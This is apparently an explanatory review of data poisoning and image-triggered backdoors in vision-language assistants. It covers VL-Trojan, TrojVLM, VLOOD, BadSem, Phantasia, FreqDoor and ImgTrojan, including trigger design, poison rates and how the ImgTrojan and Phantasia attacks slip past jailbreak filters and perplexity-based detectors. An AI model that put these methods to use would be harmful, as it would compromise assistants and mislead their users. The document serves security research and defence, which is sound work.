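# Image-triggered backdoors and stealthy data poisoning in vision-language assistants

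## How a vision-language assistant is trained, and what poisoned data changes

A vision-language assistant takes an image and a written question and returns a written answer. For example, a driver can photograph a warning light and ask what it means. Developers train the assistant's neural network by showing it hundreds of thousands of images, each with a question and a reference answer, and adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) until its answers come close to the reference answers. Few developers write all those examples themselves. They gather them from web pages and public datasets or have another AI model generate them. Anyone who can slip altered examples into these sources can influence what the finished assistant does, an attack researchers call data poisoning.

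Data poisoning can produce a backdoor. A backdoored assistant answers normally until its input contains a trigger, which may be a pattern, an object or a whole image that the attacker picked in advance. It then produces the payload, which is the behaviour the attacker planted. An attacker can also plant a backdoor without touching anybody's dataset, by training a model and giving it away. Poisoning doesn't always create a backdoor, since poisoned data can change a model's answers without any trigger.

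### The parts and the two training stages

Most open assistants follow a design that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, set out with a model they named LLaVA. The image first goes through a vision encoder, a network that turns each patch of the picture into a feature vector, a list of numbers summarising what the patch shows. LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. A projector, also known as a connector, converts each feature vector into the format in which the language model represents words. The language backbone, in LLaVA's case the open chat model Vicuna, reads the converted vectors together with the user's question and writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If $g(I)$ is the encoder's output for image $I$ and $W$ is the projector, the backbone receives

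$$H = W \cdot g(I)$$

and handles $H$ like a run of extra words beside the question.

Training happens in two stages. In the first, Liu and colleagues froze the weights of the encoder and the backbone and trained only the projector $W$, using 595,000 image-caption pairs filtered from Conceptual Captions, a web collection of about three million images. This stage trains the projector to produce vectors that the language model can use. In the second stage, visual instruction tuning, they kept the encoder frozen and trained the projector and the backbone together on 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that call for reasoning. Only the answer tokens count towards the training loss.

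GPT-4 wrote the answers in that second set from human-written captions and lists of object positions, without seeing the images. A doctored caption would therefore affect every answer generated from it.

The same group described the successor, LLaVA-1.5, in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It uses a two-layer network as its projector and was trained on more data, with 558,000 examples for the first stage and 665,000 for the second. Training took about a day on eight graphics processors. Some other models have used far more data. According to the same paper, Alibaba's Qwen-VL used 1.4 billion examples for alignment and 50 million for fine-tuning.

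Many teams now use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead of retraining the whole backbone. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $M$ unchanged and learns a small correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so the model runs on $M + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 128, this means training about 1 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. *OnceSelect* (2026), a paper on choosing training data efficiently, describes a typical run on LLaVA-1.5's design in which the encoder and the original language weights stay fixed and training updates only the LoRA adapters and the projector. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, still presents LLaVA's frozen encoder, shallow projector and strong language model as a minimal template for such assistants.

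### One objective, two sets of examples

Write $\theta$ for the weights that training may change. For an example with image $I$, question $x$ and answer $y$, the loss is $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x, I)$, which is near zero when the model gives that answer a high probability and large when it does not. If the dataset consists of a clean set $D_c$ and a poisoned set $D_p$, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{D_c} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, I) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{D_p} -\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x^*, I^*)$$

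where the starred image, question and answer are the attacker's. Someone who only contributes data has to accept $\lambda = 1$, because ordinary training counts each example once and does not distinguish the poisoned ones. Someone who runs the training can raise $\lambda$ or swap in a different loss altogether. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, writes nearly the same objective, though with an average over each set where the formula above has a sum. The sums make plainer how little weight the poison carries: 200 poisoned examples beside 20,000 clean ones supply about 1% of the terms.

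One set of weights can fit both the clean and the poisoned examples because no clean example contains the trigger, so the clean data doesn't determine the right answer when the trigger is present. The model can learn a rule for ordinary inputs and an exception for those with the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes this as two networks side by side, one doing the normal task and the other looking only for the trigger, with a last layer that switches to the attacker's output when the trigger is detected. An attacker can't add a second network to a design that the user has specified, but training on the mixed data can build the equivalent inside a single network. In the paper's classifier of handwritten digits, some first-layer filters seemed only to recognise the trigger, and the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

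A frozen encoder interferes with this arrangement, at least for simple triggers. In *VL-Trojan*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) compared the features of images with and without a conventional trigger and found that they overlapped heavily when the encoder was frozen. The trainable part of the model then receives nearly identical inputs paired with different answers.

Suppose, as an idealised case, that $n$ clean and $m$ poisoned examples had identical features. The model could assign only one probability $q$ to the payload, and the loss $-m \log q - n \log(1-q)$ is smallest at $q = m/(n+m)$. If 1% of these examples were poisoned, the model would produce the payload 1% of the time, with or without the trigger. The attacker therefore needs a trigger that the frozen encoder already separates from ordinary images, and much of the research on these attacks is about how to find one.

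### A trigger, or a whole subject

An attacker might want an assistant to praise a certain brand of baby formula. With a backdoor, the assistant would praise the brand only when a photograph contains the trigger, so someone would have to supply the trigger each time. Targeted poisoning without a trigger would make the assistant praise the brand whenever any parent shows it a photograph of the tin. The parent would have done nothing unusual and would have no reason to suspect the answer.

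The second kind of attack reaches more people, but it is also easier to discover by accident, since a tester who asks about that brand will see it. A backdoor stays hidden from anyone who lacks the trigger. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents attacks that need no trigger, such as making a model identify photographs of Donald Trump as Joe Biden or describe junk food as healthy when asked ordinary questions.

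The objective is the same sum as before, but the attacker prepares the poisoned images so that the encoder gives them features close to those of the chosen subject. When the model fits these images, its answers about the subject shift too.

Terminology varies across papers. In work on CLIP, "targeted poisoning" usually has a narrower meaning. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), which proposes a defence for such models, uses it for attacks that aim to get one particular image misclassified. BackdoorVLM classifies Xu and colleagues' method as an image-triggered backdoor of a "semantic" kind, with the subject itself as the trigger. That is formally defensible, but the benchmark then has to leave the payload's rate without the trigger blank, because there is no trigger to remove. In this report, "backdoor" always implies a trigger that somebody must supply.

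Both attacks act during training, unlike adversarial images, which fool a model nobody has tampered with. Adversarial images get most of the attention. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) lists 65 empirical works, 11 of which concern attacks on training.

### Who attacks, and with what sort of example

A data-only attacker can contribute nothing but training examples. A model-supplying attacker trains or alters a model, or one part of it such as the encoder, and hands it to others. Gu and colleagues considered the second kind. In one of their scenarios, a customer pays a dishonest firm to train a network. In the other, a developer downloads a ready-made network from a public repository and adapts it. In both, the recipient checks accuracy on private test images, and the backdoored network passes because those images contain no trigger.

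An attacker's knowledge is separate from their capabilities. Liang and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot influence training but has a copy of the vision encoder. This assumption is easy to meet in practice, since LLaVA and all three sizes of OpenFlamingo, the model they attacked, use the same publicly available type of CLIP encoder. Xu and colleagues also tested the harder case in which the attacker must prepare the poison with a different model.

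Poisoned examples can be dirty-label or clean-label. In a dirty-label example, the image and text do not match, such as a photograph of a dog with a caption about a cat. In a clean-label example, the image and text appear to match, but the attacker has changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Xu and colleagues argue that clean-label poison suits instruction tuning better because the datasets are smaller and better curated than web-scale pretraining data, so a mismatch is more likely to stand out. Human review may not give much protection, however, since one person spending ten seconds per example would need about 1,850 hours to check the 665,000 fine-tuning examples of LLaVA-1.5.

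### What the model can be made to do

A backdoored image classifier can only give a wrong category, but an assistant writes free text, so an attacker has more outputs to choose from. BackdoorVLM sorts these payloads into five kinds, shown here with an invented example of each.

| Payload | Name in BackdoorVLM | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal on cue | Targeted refusal | A stock-taking assistant declines to discuss any photograph that contains a rival firm's logo |
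| Inserted text | Malicious injection | A museum guide describes a painting correctly, then adds a line recommending one travel agency |
| Harmful answer | Jailbreak | An assistant that normally refuses to explain how to tamper with a gas meter explains it when a certain cartoon comes with the question |
| Swapped concept | Concept substitution | Every bicycle in a marked street scene becomes a wheelchair in an otherwise accurate description |
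| Wrong description of the whole image | Perceptual hijack | Any photograph with a small green star in it comes back as an empty beach at sunset |

The false narrative of the baby-formula case is a further kind, and it is the one that needs no trigger.

Some of these payloads are easier to score than others. BackdoorVLM counts a refusal only if it exactly matches a fixed sentence, and inserted text only if the answer ends in a fixed phrase. It scores harmful answers by how the reply opens, so a reply that begins agreeably but then offers nothing useful still counts as a successful attack.

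### Reading a success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is how often the payload appears on test inputs meant to activate the attack. The false activation rate is how often it appears on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants a backdoor with a high ASR and a false activation rate near zero.

Neither measure means much until the same inputs have been run through an unpoisoned model. Suppose an unpoisoned assistant mistakes the check-engine light for the low-fuel light in 30% of photographs, and a poisoned one does so in 70%. The attack success rate is 70%, but the poison accounts for 40 percentage points of it.

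Results in BackdoorVLM show the problem too. LLaVA-1.5, poisoned at a rate of about 1% with a small noise patch as trigger, complied with 32.3% of harmful requests when the patch was present. The original model complied with 35.6% without the patch, so the attack did not visibly increase compliance. In the concept-swap test with the same patch, the original model never made the swap, while the poisoned model made it on 17.1% of inputs with the trigger and 11.2% of inputs without it. Here poisoning had changed the model, but the change depended only weakly on the trigger.

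BackdoorVLM's baseline is the model before any fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's behavior, so a cleaner control is a model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison.

A trigger can also lower the accuracy of a model that has no backdoor. When Gu and colleagues added their yellow-square sticker to traffic signs, the accuracy of a network trained on clean data fell from 90.0% to 82.0% because the sticker interfered with recognition. The backdoored network's accuracy fell to 1.3%, so the backdoor clearly caused most of its drop. With a weaker attack, it might be harder to tell the backdoor's effect from the sticker's.

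Comparing results across papers is even harder. *Meta-Research on Backdoors* (2026), which has not been peer-reviewed, examined 16 papers and found that they defined attack success rate (ASR) differently, that 14 used custom or private datasets, and that only a quarter explicitly justified their assumptions about the attacker. Success rates from different papers often measure different things.

The amount of poison also causes confusion, because papers report it in two ways. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison rate is their share of the training set. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on 3,500 clean examples and saw an effect with as few as 50 poisoned ones, a rate of 1.4%. In a set of a million, 50 poisoned examples would be a rate of 0.005%. To keep the rate at 1.4% in a set the size of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data, an attacker would have to place about 9,500 poisoned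 examples.

Randomly trimming a dataset reduces the number of poisoned examples but leaves the poison rate about the same. The LLaVA-1.5 paper reports that randomly dropping up to 75% of the training examples did not significantly hurt performance. A developer who dropped 75% would cut 50 poisoned examples to about a dozen. Whether an attack depends on the rate or the count determines how well results from small experiments apply to large models, and only experiments that vary the dataset size can settle the question.

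### From stop signs to assistants

The idea began with image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into fixed categories. In 2017 Gu and colleagues trained traffic-sign classifiers that read more than 90% of stop signs as speed limits when a small sticker was present, while average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three points of a network trained on clean data. When they photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) extended the attack to models like CLIP, which learn from captions scraped off the web. With three poisoned pairs among three million, a chosen image could be assigned to a chosen category 40% of the time. Backdoors can also arise by accident. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*,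 Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found an unintentional backdoor in Conceptual Captions, the source of LLaVA's first-stage data, and in a popular open model trained on it. Assistants became a target in early 2024. That February Liang and colleagues planted a backdoor in OpenFlamingo during instruction tuning with 116 poisoned examples, and they say they were the first to study the threat in models of that type. Shadowcast appeared the same month, and *ImgTrojan* (2024) followed in March with an attack that elicited harmful answers by poisoning between one and 100 images.

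## Images that make a model say the attacker's sentence: VL-Trojan, TrojVLM and their successors

The simplest payload is a fixed sentence that the assistant outputs for every triggered image. Even this is hard to plant when the vision encoder is frozen, because a small patch in the corner of a photograph barely changes the encoder's features.

Liang and colleagues found that existing triggers can work poorly on OpenFlamingo, which keeps both the encoder and the language backbone frozen during instruction tuning and trains only the modules that connect them. They put 116 poisoned examples into an image-description dataset, a poison rate of 0.5%. Each example paired a triggered image with a sentence saying that the picture shows a banana. With the plain patch from BadNets as the trigger, the tuned model named the banana on 37.3% of triggered photographs from COCO, a standard collection of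 captioned everyday scenes. Less visible triggers from earlier work on classifiers did far worse. One hidden in the image's frequencies reached 0.8%, and a wave pattern laid over the whole picture reached 0.9%.

### Designing a trigger around the encoder

In response, Liang and colleagues built VL-Trojan, in which the attacker optimises the patch on a copy of the encoder. The optimisation pushes the features of each triggered image away from those of the same image without the trigger, and pulls the features of all triggered images into one tight group. Instruction tuning then only has to link the banana sentence to a region of feature space that clean images do not occupy.

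Most of the gain comes from separating the features of poisoned images from those of clean images. At a poison rate of 0.25%, the plain patch had an ASR of 0.7%. A patch optimised only to group the poisoned images' features together reached 16.6%, since a tight group helps little if it still sits among the clean images. Optimising only for separation gave 89.0%, and combining the two gave 96.7%.

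With the full 116 poisoned examples, VL-Trojan reached an ASR of 99.8% on COCO. The payload also carried over between tasks. When the researchers poisoned a spot-the-difference dataset and then asked for captions, the ASR was 99.98%. Even 23 poisoned examples, a rate of 0.1%, gave an ASR above 80%. The attacker in these experiments controls only the training data.

The attack barely changed caption quality on clean images. Liang and colleagues measured a CIDEr score of 87.19 with the attack and 87.17 without it. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote for the same image. They did not report a false activation rate, and the average CIDEr score would barely change if "banana" wrongly appeared in the caption of one clean image in 200.

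The tight group is also a weakness. Liang and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a developer could search a dataset for images whose features nearly match one another and differ from everything else. A developer who uses a public encoder can compute exactly the features the attacker optimised, so this check looks easy to run.

The design depends on having the right encoder, so the researchers also attacked the same model with triggers optimised on other encoders. They then added a text trigger, a short string of characters inserted into the user's question and chosen to change the question's representation as much as possible.

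| Encoder used to design the image trigger | ASR, image trigger alone | ASR, image and text triggers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 (the one in the victim model) | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.10% | 97.72% |
| ViT-H/14 | 0.68% | 99.64% |
| RN50 | 64.62% | 99.78% |

The image trigger was useless for two of the three substitute encoders, so the typed string must have caused most of the attack's success. That changes who can set off the backdoor, because an attacker could print an image trigger on a poster and wait for someone to photograph it, but a text trigger has to get into the question as well. The text trigger also needs more poisoned data, since on its own it had an ASR of 1% at a poisoning rate of 0.25%.

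The February 2024 preprint reported a lead of 62.5 points over earlier attacks (99.8% against 37.3% for the plain patch). In the July 2025 journal version, which covers more model architectures, Liang and colleagues put the lead at 15.68 points. If VL-Trojan still scored close to 100%, the competing attacks must have reached about 84%. Ordinary triggers would then be much more effective than they appeared in the preprint, and the next attack gives a reason to believe this.

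### A phrase inside a correct answer

Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) designed *TrojVLM* to insert the attacker's text into an otherwise correct answer, because a user would notice a plainly wrong one, such as a street described as a banana. A triggered photograph of a dog might produce "a dog running along", then a web address, then "a sandy beach". They tested a single word, a sentence and a web address as the inserted text.

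Their main target was BLIP-2, which links a frozen encoder to a frozen language backbone through a small trainable network called the Q-Former, which serves as the projector. The attacker is a model supplier who has all the training data and full control of the training but changes only the Q-Former. To make a poisoned example, the researchers added a small square of pixels, covering less than 0.8% of the image, to a picture and inserted the target text at a random place in its correct caption.

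Captions with a foreign phrase in the middle are bad teaching material for a language model. The ordinary training loss scores each token only by the probability the model gave to exactly that token, and when Lyu and colleagues relied on it alone, the model sometimes repeated the target text or described someone "eating a spoon". They therefore added a second term, which they call the semantic preservation loss. A language model represents every token by a vector, its embedding, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the correct token at position $i$ and $\bar e_i$ is the embedding the model predicts there, the total loss for an answer of $N$ tokens is

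$$L = L_{\text{LM}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\bar e_i, e_i)$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss. Under the extra term, a near-synonym of the right word costs less than an unrelated word, which helps to hold the rest of the sentence to the content of the picture.

The ASR was between 97.5% and 99.7% across three captioning datasets and two question-answering datasets. To check the rest of the answer, the researchers deleted the target text and scored what remained. On triggered images from Flickr8k, a set of about 8,000 captioned photographs, the CIDEr score was at least 114.3, compared with 113.5 for the clean model on clean images.

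An ordinary patch and the ordinary loss account for nearly all of the attack's performance. Removing the new loss lowered the CIDEr score on triggered Flickr8k images by 2.3 to 5.9 points and the ASR by at most 1.5 points.

This is odd, because the plain patch had struggled on OpenFlamingo, and BLIP-2's encoder is just as frozen. The most likely explanation is that TrojVLM used more poison. In its tests of the poison rate, the quality of the text dropped slightly at 5% and recovered at 10%. These rates are 10 to 20 times the rate in VL-Trojan's main experiment. Liang and colleagues' figures also support this explanation, since doubling the poison rate from 0.25% to 0.5% raised the plain patch's success rate from 0.7% to 37.3%. Heavily overlapping features still differ slightly, and with enough examples training can pick up the difference.

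A patch also changes a few image tokens greatly, even if it barely changes the picture as a whole. When Lyu and colleagues blanked out all the image tokens except the 1% or so that covered the patch, the ASR stayed high. The two models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, the frozen encoder seems to be a serious obstacle for an attacker who can slip in only a hundred examples, but a minor one for an attacker who runs the training.

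### Planting the phrase without the victim's data

TrojVLM assumes that the attacker has the data used to tune the victim model, but someone who downloads a finished model to republish a tampered copy usually doesn't. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives this second attacker only the clean model and 3,000 image-text pairs from a different public dataset. The attack, VLOOD, adds a triggered copy of each pair with the target phrase in its text, so half of the training set is poisoned. Like TrojVLM, it changes only the Q-Former.

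Getting the phrase in is easy under these conditions. The trouble is keeping it out of everything else. After ordinary training on the 6,000 pairs, the model inserted the phrase into 99.9% of captions for triggered images and also into 62.7% of captions for clean ones. VLOOD adds three corrections:

- **Clean knowledge preservation.** The attacker keeps an untouched copy of the original model and penalises the tampered one whenever its next-word probabilities on clean images drift away from the copy's.
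- **Conceptual consistency preservation.** On triggered images, the attacker penalises the distance between predicted and correct token embeddings, much as in TrojVLM but with a different measure of distance.
- **Dynamic weights.** After each pass through the data, the attacker shifts weight towards whichever half, clean or poisoned, the model is handling worse.

| Training objective | False activation rate | ASR | CIDEr on clean images |
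|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 62.7% | 99.9% | 111.9 |
| With clean knowledge preservation | 0% | 0% | 114.0 |
| With conceptual consistency preservation | 85.2% | 99.9% | 107.6 |
| With dynamic weights | 0% | 99.9% | 104.0 |
| With all three | 0% | 99.9% | 115.0 |

In the second row, tying the model to its clean copy on clean images removed the backdoor completely, even though half of the examples were still teaching it. The method has to balance this constraint against the poisoned examples, and it works only because this attacker, unlike one who can only poison data, can set the weights.

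VLOOD's "out-of-distribution" data is fairly similar to its test data. The captioning experiments train on one of Flickr8k, Flickr30k and COCO and test on another, and all three consist of captioned everyday photographs. These experiments don't test a larger shift, such as using everyday photographs to tamper with a model for chest X-rays. The tampering also lowered question-answering accuracy on clean images, from 45.0 to 39.4 on OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, and from 66.1 to 60.9 on the broader VQAv2. A customer who ran the same benchmark on the original model and the republished copy would see a drop of more than five points.

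Lyu and colleagues also report that two existing defences failed. Beatrix, which looks for abnormal activation patterns, found 3.57% of the poisoned examples, and Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers among the features, left the ASR at 99.9%. Both defences come from work on classifiers, which have a fixed set of target classes to examine. The test also suits this attacker poorly, because it used both methods to filter poisoned examples out of the training data, and in VLOOD's scenario the attacker does the training and has no reason to filter. The result is therefore of little relevance to someone who downloads the finished model and never sees the data.

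### A mismatch as the trigger

The patch is another weak point, because scanners exist that search for small recurring patterns. Designing a patch as carefully as VL-Trojan's also requires access to an encoder. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes BadSem, an attack that uses no patch and is triggered by a mismatch between the image and the question. If a user asks about the red curtain and the photograph shows a white one, the model gives the attacker's output. If the user asks about a red bus and the bus is red, it answers normally.

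In BadSem, the attacker can only poison the training data and knows nothing about the model or how the developer will train it. The researchers collected questions that mention a colour or a common object, then created mismatches between question and picture by changing the word in the question or by editing the picture to recolour or replace the object. A frozen encoder probably doesn't prevent this attack, because it already represents colours and objects well.

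Across four open models the average ASR was over 98%, and a poison rate of 1% was enough. A backdoor planted with questions from one dataset worked on another dataset nearly 99% of the time. One planted with edited pictures also responded to edited questions, with an ASR above 98.7%, so the models had apparently learned the disagreement rather than traces of the editing software. Zhong and colleagues tried two defences, a protective system prompt and further fine-tuning, and neither had much effect.

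People make this kind of mismatch by accident. Zhong and colleagues list children who call every tablet an iPad, colour-blind users, and shoppers who confuse pork with beef as examples of how the backdoor could activate without the attacker's help. Such accidents would also make the backdoor much less secret, and so less attractive to attackers, because the first customers to misname a colour would get the attacker's output and complain.

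### Removing the phrase, and a payload without one

All of these attacks make the model produce recognisable text. VLOOD's phrase is "bad model with backdoor injection", and TrojVLM's web address contains the words "attack successfully". Such phrases suit research because they can be scored by exact match and no clean model would produce them by chance. In use, they would reveal the backdoor at the first triggered image. A real attacker would want less conspicuous text, such as a plausible address for a fake support page, and these experiments do not measure how often users would notice or follow it.

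Software can notice the phrase too. Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Phantasia*, adapted ONION, a filter from work on text-only models. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For each word $s_i$ in an answer $s$, the filter computes

$$F_i = \mathrm{PPL}(s) - \mathrm{PPL}(s_{\setminus i})$$

where $s_{\setminus i}$ is the answer with that word removed. A large positive value means that the sentence reads much more naturally without the word. The original filter had trouble with phrases of several words, probably because removing one word of a foreign phrase leaves the others just as out of place. Tran and Nguyen's version, ONION-R, removes the worst words repeatedly until the remaining scores look like those of an ordinary sentence. It cut TrojVLM's ASR from 98.2% to 1.8% and VLOOD's from 93.2% to 2.9%.

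A companion method, STRIP-P, perturbs the user's image with several clean images and measures how much the perplexity of the answers varies. Answers about a normal photograph change as its content changes, while a fixed payload stays the same. The method separated nearly all triggered images from clean ones for two published attacks.

Phantasia, the attack Tran and Nguyen then built, is meant to survive both checks. When the trigger is present, the model ignores the user's question and answers a hidden one that the attacker chose in advance. If $q$ is the user's question, $q_t$ the hidden one and $\tau$ the trigger, the attacker wants

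$$f(I + \tau,\; q) = f(I,\; q_t)$$

In a driving example, a user asks which object is closest, but the model answers a hidden question and names the second closest. The answer is fluent, so ONION-R has no odd words to remove. It also depends on the image, so it varies when STRIP-P perturbs the image. The hidden question has to suit almost any image. If it asked which sport the people are playing, the model would give the same refusal for most photographs, which would expose the attack.

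The attacker is a dishonest model provider who controls the whole training process but not the data customers later use for fine-tuning. The provider trains two copies of the model. The teacher copy learns to answer the hidden question on triggered images. The copy to be released learns to give the teacher's answers when a triggered image comes with an ordinary user's question. The trigger is faint random noise of the kind a camera produces in poor light, so some unaltered photographs might activate the backdoor.

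Tran and Nguyen report higher success rates than earlier attacks across several models and defences. But the hidden question stays the same whatever the user asks. If someone asks how many dogs are in the picture and the hidden question is about the second-closest object, the reply "a blue car" fits the photograph but doesn't answer the user's question. The driving example works because the two questions happen to be similar. A filter would have a better chance against Phantasia if it compared the reply with the user's question instead of checking the reply alone, though an attacker who knows what customers will ask could choose a hidden question to match.

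### Triggers in image frequencies

A patch trigger sits in one place, where a person or a detector can find it. *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) instead spreads a slight change over the whole image. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light to fine texture. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall and carries most of the picture's visible structure. FreqDoor keeps the phases of a clean image and blends some of its amplitudes with those of another picture.

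This trigger is similar to the kind that had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.8% in Liang and colleagues' tests, but Prodhan and colleagues report 99.6% for BLIP-2 on Flickr8k. Their attacker has full access to the model, trains only its projector with a loss like TrojVLM's, and poisons 40% of the training set. The contrast further suggests that the amount of poison and the control over training determine whether an ordinary trigger works when the encoder is frozen.

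On COCO, the ASR depended heavily on the model. It was 89.3% for BLIP-2, 83.6% for its relative InstructBLIP and 54.5% for LLaVA. On Flickr8k it was at least 98.4% for all three. The LLaVA figure on COCO matters most for open assistants, because most of them follow LLaVA's design. TrojVLM and VLOOD did not report results on LLaVA. Their near-perfect rates come from BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, all models from 2023.

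The models are small as well. The language backbone in FreqDoor's BLIP-2 has 2.7 billion parameters, the largest in VL-Trojan's experiments has 7 billion, and BadSem's Llama model has 11 billion in total. Larger models may not be safer, since Liang and colleagues found that most attacks worked better when they replaced a 1-billion-parameter backbone with a 7-billion-parameter one from the same family. But they compared only one pair of models, and no one in these papers attacked a frontier system. The tasks are narrow too. Every attack here targets captions or questions about a picture, so the results are weak evidence about long conversations or work with documents.

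FreqDoor's comparison with other attacks is of little use. Its figures for those attacks on BLIP-2 are identical to the ones in the VLOOD paper, which come from a different set-up that trained on 6,000 borrowed pairs. The caption scores don't seem to be on the same scale either. On METEOR, another measure of caption quality, FreqDoor's BLIP-2 scores 0.54 on clean images, while VLOOD's scores 0.31 with the same model family and dataset.

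The trigger is also easier to see than the paper's word "imperceptible" suggests. When the researchers confined the change to middle or high frequencies, where it is hardest to see, the ASR was 4% or less on all three models. With low frequencies, the ASR was between 50% and 56%, but the change was more noticeable.

Detectors had mixed success. Spectral Signatures did no better than chance on InstructBLIP and LLaVA, while Beatrix, which had failed against VLOOD, ranked a triggered image above a clean one 99% of the time on BLIP-2. Simple image processing was more effective against the attack. Compressing the Flickr8k images as JPEGs cut the ASR to between 53% and 64%. Slight blurring left it at 76% for InstructBLIP and 62% for BLIP-2, but cut it from 98.4% to 8.5% for LLaVA.

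## A few miscaptioned images that unlock harmful answers: ImgTrojan

A planted sentence can do more harm if the model goes on to obey it. In *ImgTrojan*, researchers at the University of Hong Kong planted a jailbreak prompt, a message written to get a model to answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The poisoned model gives this prompt as its description of a certain picture. The prompt is then part of the conversation, and the model often answers the harmful request that comes next.

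### How a caption becomes an instruction

The attacker adds ordinary photographs to a captioning dataset and replaces a few of the captions with the jailbreak text. When a developer fine-tunes an assistant on this dataset, the model learns to output the jailbreak text for those few photographs, just as it learns ordinary captions for the others. The poisoned examples contain no harmful request or answer.

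Later the attacker uploads one of the same photographs and asks for a description. The model writes out the text it memorised, and the attacker makes the harmful request in the next turn. The attacker's messages contain only a photograph, a routine question and the harmful request, so a filter that scans users' messages for known jailbreak prompts finds none.

The trigger is the exact training image. The frozen encoder is less of an obstacle here than it was for small patches, probably because a whole photograph already has features of its own. The researchers tested exact copies, so their results don't show whether a cropped or recompressed copy would also work. If the attacker uses a private photograph, other people are unlikely to activate the backdoor by accident. A public photograph is riskier because anyone who asks the model to describe it will see the jailbreak text.

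The attack only tampers with training data, but the researchers chose popular prompts from a public website and checked that the typed versions worked on a target model. A real attacker would want some way to run the same check. The poison is dirty-label, and anyone who read one of these captions would notice it.

### The experiment

The main target was the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. The researchers took a public set of about 10,000 images captioned by OpenAI's GPT-4V and used 9,198 for training and 1,023 for testing. They replaced 92, nine, five or one of the training captions with a jailbreak text and fine-tuned the language backbone and projector with LoRA. The model saw every image four times in each pass through the data, each time with a differently worded request to describe it, so it had several chances to memorise the text even from a single poisoned image.

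ImgTrojan uses two jailbreak texts. The more effective one in these tests tells the model to play its own opposite, and the other asks how a fictional character would reply. The harmful requests came from online forums and existing datasets. The researchers kept a request only if at least one baseline attack had worked on it with an unpoisoned model. This filter removes the requests that the model refuses most firmly, so the success rates overstate how often the attack would work on harmful requests in general.

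GPT-3.5 Turbo graded each answer as safe or harmful according to written guidelines, and its grades matched human judgement on 91% of a random sample. The researchers also graded the same answers with Llama Guard, an open model that Meta trained to recognise harmful content.

| Poisoned images | Stronger text, GPT-3.5 grades | Stronger text, Llama Guard grades | Weaker text, GPT-3.5 grades | Weaker text, Llama Guard grades |
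|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 (1%) | 83.5% | 44.6% | 28.1% | 23.0% |
| 9 (0.1%) | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 (0.05%) | 62.5% | 68.0% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| 1 (0.01%) | 60.0% | 80.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The peer-reviewed version of *ImgTrojan*, published in 2025, gives 92 of 9,198 images as "0.01%". The correct share is 1%, and the other shares in that column are also a hundred times too small. If 0.01% were correct, 92 images would have compromised a model trained on 920,000.

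### What one image achieves

The headline result is that a single poisoned image raised the ASR by 51.2 percentage points, from 8.8% to 60.0%. The 8.8% is the rate for a copy of LLaVA that the researchers fine-tuned on the same captions without poison. That copy is the right control, but the original LLaVA already answered 21.6% of the harmful requests with no attack, so training on captions seems to have made the model less compliant.

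An attacker would care more about the gain over the original model, which is 38.4 points, and would also want to know how well typing the jailbreak text works. On the original model, the two typed texts reached 48.6% and 69.2%. The text that reached 69.2% worked worse than the other through images, but typing it was more effective than using the single poisoned image.

The one-image result also seems to rest on very few answers. Llama Guard's percentages for nine, five and one images match rounded multiples of 1/45, 1/25 and 1/5 respectively, as they would if five answers were graded per poisoned image. If so, the 60% for one image means three harmful answers out of five, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 95%. The zeros for the weaker text would be just as uncertain. A model could quite plausibly memorise one odd caption after seeing it several times, but the experiment is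 weak evidence of how often a single image would be enough. The result for 92 images is much firmer because it would rest on about 460 answers.

That result depends on the grader, though. GPT-3.5 rated 83.5% of the answers harmful and Llama Guard 44.6%. For the original model, the figures were 21.6% and 0.9%. Across the main experiments, the researchers report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 between the two graders, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. They write that the ASR generally falls as the number of poisoned images falls, but by Llama Guard's grades for the stronger text, the ASR rises each time that number falls. Under both graders, 92 poisoned images still raise compliance far above the original model's.

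### Why the attack needs two turns

All the rates in the table come from two-turn conversations. When the researchers put the image and the harmful request in a single message, 92 poisoned images gave an ASR of 20.3% with the stronger text, about the same as the original LLaVA with no attack, and 0.4% with the weaker one. A harmful request isn't a request for a description, so it doesn't prompt the model to write out the memorised text, and most of the effect disappears without that text in the conversation.

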